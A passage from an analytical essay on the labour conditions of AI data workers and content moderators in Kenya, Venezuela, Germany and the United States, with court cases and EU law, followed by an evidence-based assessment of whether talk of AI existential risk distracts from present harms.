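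The team acknowledges several difficulties. Miceli wrote that every suggested edit "felt like a small betrayal", because making a text clearer might make it less the worker's own. The research made some people relive their trauma, and she wished she had brought in a therapist sooner. One community researcher supported neoliberal economics and criticised socialism. The project has its roots in Marx, and the team wondered whether it had taken the workers' politics for granted. Participants also disagreed about who they were. Some moderators in Kenya called themselves tech workers, while those in Germany insisted that they were data workers. A group of labellers on task platforms thought moderators were better protected than labellers. Findings about one of these groups may not hold for the others.

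### Evidence from outside the project

Journalists and academics have described similar conditions. Billy Perrigo's 2023 investigation for TIME, *The $2 Per Hour Workers Who Made ChatGPT Safer*, reported that Sama employees in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for an OpenAI filter. That work ended before ChatGPT's release in 2022, but the wage is close to the one Gebrekidan gives for moderators at the same company.

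More recent reports describe similar conditions. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025), from a research group at Oxford that rates companies' labour standards, says that workers at outsourcing firms earn barely more than the minimum wage, especially once unpaid labour is counted. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) reports on a survey of AI workers in Kenya and describes a former moderator whose employer, a large American outsourcing firm, repeatedly put her "on the bench" for months, with no stable income and no return date.

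A platform's hourly rate can overstate what a data worker takes home. Julian Posada interviewed 38 people about data work in Venezuela. Contexts' *shedding the wealth* summarises the finding that the platform, a cryptocurrency bank and a local broker may each take a fee before a worker has money to spend. Alexis Chávez, a Venezuelan, has worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk for nearly a decade and has only ever been paid in credit to spend at Amazon. For the Data Workers' Inquiry, he interviewed seven people in seven countries who were or had been paid the same way. *The Impact of Gift Card Payments on MTurk Workers* (Chávez, 2024) reports that they had to turn the credit into cash to cover rent or food, and lost a significant part of their wages doing so.

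### The companies' replies and the Kenyan courts

According to Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content*, Meta says it takes its responsibility to reviewers seriously and has independent auditors check its contractors, but that the contractors are responsible for day-to-day employment. Sama has called many of the allegations inaccurate or misleading, and says moderation was a small part of its business. It told the publishers of *I was a content moderator for Facebook*, an article by a former employee, that it stopped moderating content in March 2023. It also told them that the Kenyan court had asked both sides not to discuss the litigation with the media.

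The strength of Meta's answer depends on how much control it had over the work. According to Gebrekidan, Meta's software assigned each post to a moderator and tracked how they handled it, experts in Dublin wrote the rules, and Sama arranged shifts to suit the client. If so, Sama had limited ability to slow the work down.

Kenyan courts have been considering moderators' lawsuits for more than four years. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) recounts that Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued over conditions at Sama in May 2022. Another 43 moderators brought a case in March 2023, arguing that Meta was responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. The number of claimants later rose to 185. The claimants say that the companies dismissed them for trying to form a union, and that Majorel, the next contractor,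 refused to hire anyone from Sama. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that they could sue Meta in Kenya, but it did not decide whether their claims were valid.

The dispute was still going on in late 2026. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reported a claim of 120 million shillings per person. In November, Ngugi (2026) was still asking in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* who is accountable for the harm. The claimants can't count on much help from the state. In *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026), writing about a separate case against Meta, argues that the government has in effect taken the company's side because it wants outsourcing jobs.

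### Whether the pay beats the alternatives

The best argument for the industry is that a wage that looks terrible in Berlin may be the best on offer in Nairobi, and people presumably take the work because their other options are worse. Several of the inquiries support this. Al Hammada felt that she had "returned to life" on her first paid project, and Humans in the Loop's *Beneficiary Testimonials* tells her story as one of training and promotion. Chávez is grateful for work that supported him through Venezuela's economic collapse. Ranta knew the salary was small but preferred it to having no work in Soweto.

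In March 2024 the task platform Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in African countries. Musau (2024), in *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*, noted that the site was popular with young Kenyans who had no job or a badly paid one. *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) recorded testimony from people who struggled after losing the work. Chris couldn't pay his rent and moved in with a friend, and Victor had no money for his sick child's medical bills. These accounts suggest that some workers could not easily have earned as much elsewhere.

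But part of that loss was money they had already earned. In December 2023 AirTM, the service that paid them, began investigating their Remotasks income. It then froze accounts, saying workers had obtained the funds improperly, and sent the money back to Remotasks. Losing several months' savings would hurt even someone who immediately found a better job. So the closure gives some support to the argument about local wages, but it also shows that the headline rate leaves out the risk of never receiving the money.

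The argument also assumes that workers know what they are agreeing to. A moderator who expected to work in a call centre did not choose to watch murders for $1.50 an hour. A worker who is better off with the job still has a fair complaint if her employer keeps her insurance contributions. The usual way of paying for such work is also not the only one possible. *How do platforms pay data workers?* examines a scheme in which Remotasks itself offered Venezuelans a minimum hourly wage, training and bonuses from March 2020 to April 2021.

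Local wages matter more for remedies. Mark Graham, who directs Fairwork, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that companies can easily move these jobs between countries, creating "a race to the bottom" in pay and protection. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing another Meta contract, which it had tried to keep, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Whatever its reasons, a single client could end more than a thousand jobs. If Kenya alone raised its standards, some of the work would probably move elsewhere. Rules that bind the client wherever it buys labour would avoid much of that problem.

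### Data workers in Germany and the United States

Three of the community researchers moderated Facebook and Instagram in Germany for Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcing firm. Their podcast names Telus and Meta despite strict non-disclosure agreements. To protect them, the team distorted their voices and recorded in German, since colleagues might have recognised their accents in English. Unlike moderators at Sama, the three had a workers' council. They also belonged to the trade union ver.di, but it gave them no legal protection. Telus told the Bureau that it has "a comprehensive well-being framework" and offers unlimited wellness breaks. This would allow much more time than 20 minutes twice a week, if moderators can take the breaks without falling behind on their targets.

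American workers have similar complaints. Facebook settled with moderators in the United States in 2020, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'*. In 2025 the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and about a quarter relied on public assistance. A union's survey is likely to attract dissatisfied workers, as the Data Workers' Inquiry does. The median wage was still around ten times what Sama paid its moderators, though living costs are much higher in the United States.

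DAIR's supporters often say that the burden of data work falls mainly on the Global South. The evidence supports this for low pay and missing legal protection. It is weaker for psychological harm, because a video of a killing is no less distressing to watch in Germany than in the Global South, and NZ Herald lists Ireland and Poland alongside India and the Philippines among the places where Meta's contractors work. The inquiry can't show how the burden is divided between regions, because the team chose its participants partly for geographical variety.

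Whether workers are migrants may matter as much as where they work. Moderators in the European industry are typically migrants, and the sociologist Antonio Casilli, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes the industry's contracts as non-disclosure agreements in disguise. The South Africans and Ethiopians at Sama and the Syrians in Lebanon were also migrants. Workers whose visas depend on the job, or who have no right to do any other, will find it hard to refuse bad conditions whether the country is rich or poor.

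## Does talk of existential risk crowd out present harms?

Governments could act on many of data workers' complaints, but the distraction claim holds that talk of existential risk makes them less likely to. People who make this claim may mean that such talk lowers public concern about present harms, takes up news coverage, or displaces laws and money. Each version needs separate evidence, because people can keep worrying about their jobs even when the newspapers they read are full of stories about rogue AI.

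Each version also depends on something being scarce, whether people's capacity to worry, space in the news, or the time and budgets of legislators and funders. Even then, a new topic does not always displace an old one. Suppose a parliamentary committee has ten hearing days a year and gives four to present harms from AI and six to other subjects, such as broadband. Then a warning about extinction alarms the chair. If AI keeps its four days and existential risk takes two of them, present harms lose half their time. But if the chair gives AI eight days, with three for existential risk, present harms get five days, one more than before, and the other subjects drop from six days to two.

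Talk of existential risk reduces the time spent discussing present harms only if it takes up more time than it adds to the total spent discussing AI. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concerns about AI mostly go together and only sometimes compete. Whether that is right depends on the evidence in each case.

### Public concern

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited participants through the survey site Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one had 4,800 Americans.

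Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the groups' responses.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings.

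| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
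| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the 69 were true, three or four would probably still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

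The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Nearly all their ratings of present harms also rose slightly, though most of these increases could be chance. If people had a fixed amount of worry, those ratings should have fallen. The exception was in May, when participants' rating of the impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points, which after adjustment only just missed the 5% threshold for statistical significance. This fall did not recur in June, though the margin of error implied by the published June figures is consistent with a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but not much more. The June experiment had no British participants, so an effect confined to Britain is still possible, though there is no obvious reason to expect one.

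In June, participants overall also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. Hoes and Gilardi reported no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. That statement fits the results better than the flat denial in the article's title.

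The experiments measured people's views just after they had read five headlines, and years of coverage might affect those views differently. The article discusses present harms including bias, misinformation and job losses, but not the exploitation of data workers. Many participants may never have heard of data work, in which case they could hardly become less concerned about it.

No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September of that year, treats the finding as evidence that talk of existential risk does not distract individual readers, but leaves open its effects on funding and regulators' attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised them least. If warnings of extinction rarely move people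 to act, they probably don't draw much energy away from labour campaigns.

### News coverage

Existential risk takes up less of the news than the distraction claim might suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted a worldwide sample of news articles by the kinds of risk they discussed. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles, compared with 50.6% for societal risks and 32.9% for risks to legal and other rights. Some articles covered more than one kind, since the shares for all six categories add up to about 115%. Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on present harms, the loss would have been about 7% of the sample.

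However, a front-page story about extinction may matter more than its share of the total suggests. Environmental risks, which DAIR also cares about, appeared in only 1.86% of articles. A share measured over one period also can't show whether talk of extinction displaced coverage of present harms. Testing that would require counting stories about data work before and after the warnings of spring 2023 and comparing them with coverage of AI as a whole.

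Another comparison, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), found that journalists emphasize tangible social harms more than research papers do. Google searches give a rough idea of what readers did next. After the warnings, searches for Gebru and for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, were somewhat higher than before, and searches for Bender were slightly lower. Interest in AI was rising anyway, so the warnings may not have caused these changes.

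### Money and official agendas

DAIR kept receiving funding after existential risk became prominent. The Ford Foundation gave the institute $1 million over three years in 2021, then $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a higher annual rate. Ford also gave more to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but they don't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction. They also don't cover the years since, and there seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that does.

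Official agendas from late 2023 support both answers. President Biden's executive order on AI covered advanced models as well as bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, which suggests that attention to AI can expand to include both kinds of concern. At the British government's AI Safety Summit, held within days of the order, the two seemed closer to competing for limited time. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those other bodies do the work, but if they don't, the summit's focus took attention away from present harms.

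Rejecting talk of extinction does not necessarily put data workers on the agenda. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords has called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. The nearer dangers listed in the paper are cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The list does not include the treatment of moderators, who spend their days looking at some of this material.

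Researchers were less divided than they appeared in the argument over the pause letter. In June 2023 the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) published a statement that more than 250 members of its community eventually signed. It welcomed calls to develop AI in ways that protect fundamental rights, and urged policymakers to use researchers' existing tools for auditing or resisting harmful systems. Gebru signed it, as did AI safety researchers David Krueger and Andrew Critch, and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

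The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, also signed. In a comment quoted by VentureBeat, Nelson said on behalf of an AI policy working group that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" need urgent attention. The FAccT statement gave biased healthcare algorithms and misinformation as examples of harm but did not mention data workers. The statement is good evidence that the two groups could support the same policies, but weaker evidence that either would make labour a priority.

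### What lawmakers did about data work

In 2023, a few months after the extinction warnings, US Senator Edward Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal wrote to nine companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, to ask how they treated the people who train and moderate their systems. They requested answers by 11 October. Kauffman and Hanna (2023), in *Turkopticon and The Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute Applaud Congressional Letter*, reported that the letter cited research by DAIR and by Turkopticon, an organisation of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers.

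The letter could not compel the companies to reply. A month later, Turkopticon's *AI Worker Letter to Schumer*, which DAIR and 22 other organisations also signed, told the Senate majority leader that the companies had "failed to adequately answer". Talk of existential risk did not keep the subject out of Congress, but there is no sign that it helped raise it either, since the research behind the letter to the companies came from labour campaigners. Bernie Sanders signed that letter and later hosted the panel on AI's existential threat, so for him, at least, concern about one did not prevent concern about the other.

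In Europe, workers spoke to legislators directly. EnCOre (2024), a project on data work in Europe, brought a panel of workers from task platforms to a forum at the European Parliament on 22 February 2024. Unions and campaigners at the forum were pressing for the Platform Work Directive. In November, Miceli, the sociologist Antonio Casilli and Leïla Chaibi, a member of the Parliament, organised another event there with data workers from Colombia, Italy, Spain, Syria and the United States.

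The Data Workers' Inquiry contributed to this lobbying. The three moderators at Telus Digital in Germany turned the demands in their podcast into a letter to members of the Parliament, and Miceli read it aloud at a hearing. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan who does data work from Colombia, testified there based on a statement she and her peers wrote together.

Casilli (2024), in *AI Workers Go To Brussels*, called the February forum "a key turning point" in the directive's adoption. He was an organiser of the forum and probably overstates its effect. According to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), governments adopted the directive on 14 October 2024 after nearly three years of negotiation. The talks were therefore well under way before the pause letter appeared, and the surge of interest in existential risk did not stop them.

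The directive is the main new binding law that could help data workers. If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must explain how their software evaluates workers, and only a human may suspend or dismiss them. The directive covers online work, so it should help someone in Spain who labels pictures through a task platform. But it applies only to work done in the European Union, so it doesn't help an annotator in Lebanon or a moderator in Nairobi.

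Even in Europe, most workers are still waiting for the directive's protections. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that all but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) found in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft. There is no evidence that concern about existential risk caused the delay. Most of the public argument has been about delivery riders and taxi drivers, and Germany abstained in 2024 because its governing coalition was split.

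In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the first binding convention on platform work. The ITF celebrated it on behalf of transport unions in *Historic victory for platform workers*. The convention may set a wider rule, but it will bind only the countries that ratify it.

Some African content moderators have tried using the General Data Protection Regulation, a European law that predates this dispute. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), three workers from the outsourcing firm Teleperformance and two from Sama used it to request the files their former employers held on them. They ran into a broken link and repeated demands to resubmit, and the files they received lacked data they knew existed. The law applies across borders, but using it takes a lot of effort for a worker who has just lost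 a job. An interviewee in Context's *Q&A* saw more potential in supply-chain laws, which make companies in rich countries responsible for conditions at their suppliers.

### Which risks companies discuss with governments

Critics of the industry can accept everything that Hoes and Gilardi found and still reasonably argue that officials could hear less and less about labour while the public's concern stays the same. Companies get far more time with ministers than data workers do, and they can choose which risks to bring up. An executive who warns of a future catastrophe offers expertise that the government needs, while one who discusses moderators' pay gives officials a reason to inspect the company.

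There is some evidence that talk of existential risk crowds out present harms. Heads of leading AI companies signed a public statement on extinction in May 2023, but later that year, by the campaigners' account, the industry gave Congress poor answers about data work. Companies have also lobbied to conceal another present harm, the environmental impact of individual data centres. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to scrap a confidentiality clause that keeps this information secret. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that the members blamed industry lobbying for the clause.

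Both cases show companies avoiding scrutiny, but neither shows that talk of extinction helped them avoid it. A firm can ignore a senator's letter or lobby for secrecy without mentioning superhuman machines. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation may well distract governments from present harms, but questions whether talk of existential risk made those executives prominent. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. The paper also notes that companies do discuss present harms when these threaten their brands, and that OpenAI's restrictive agreements covered harms of every kind.

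Records of lobbying meetings and successive drafts of a law could test the critics' account. It would be strong evidence for their account if a clause on data workers disappeared from a draft after companies had asked officials to focus on catastrophic risk. Neither the congressional letter nor the directive has yet provided such an example.
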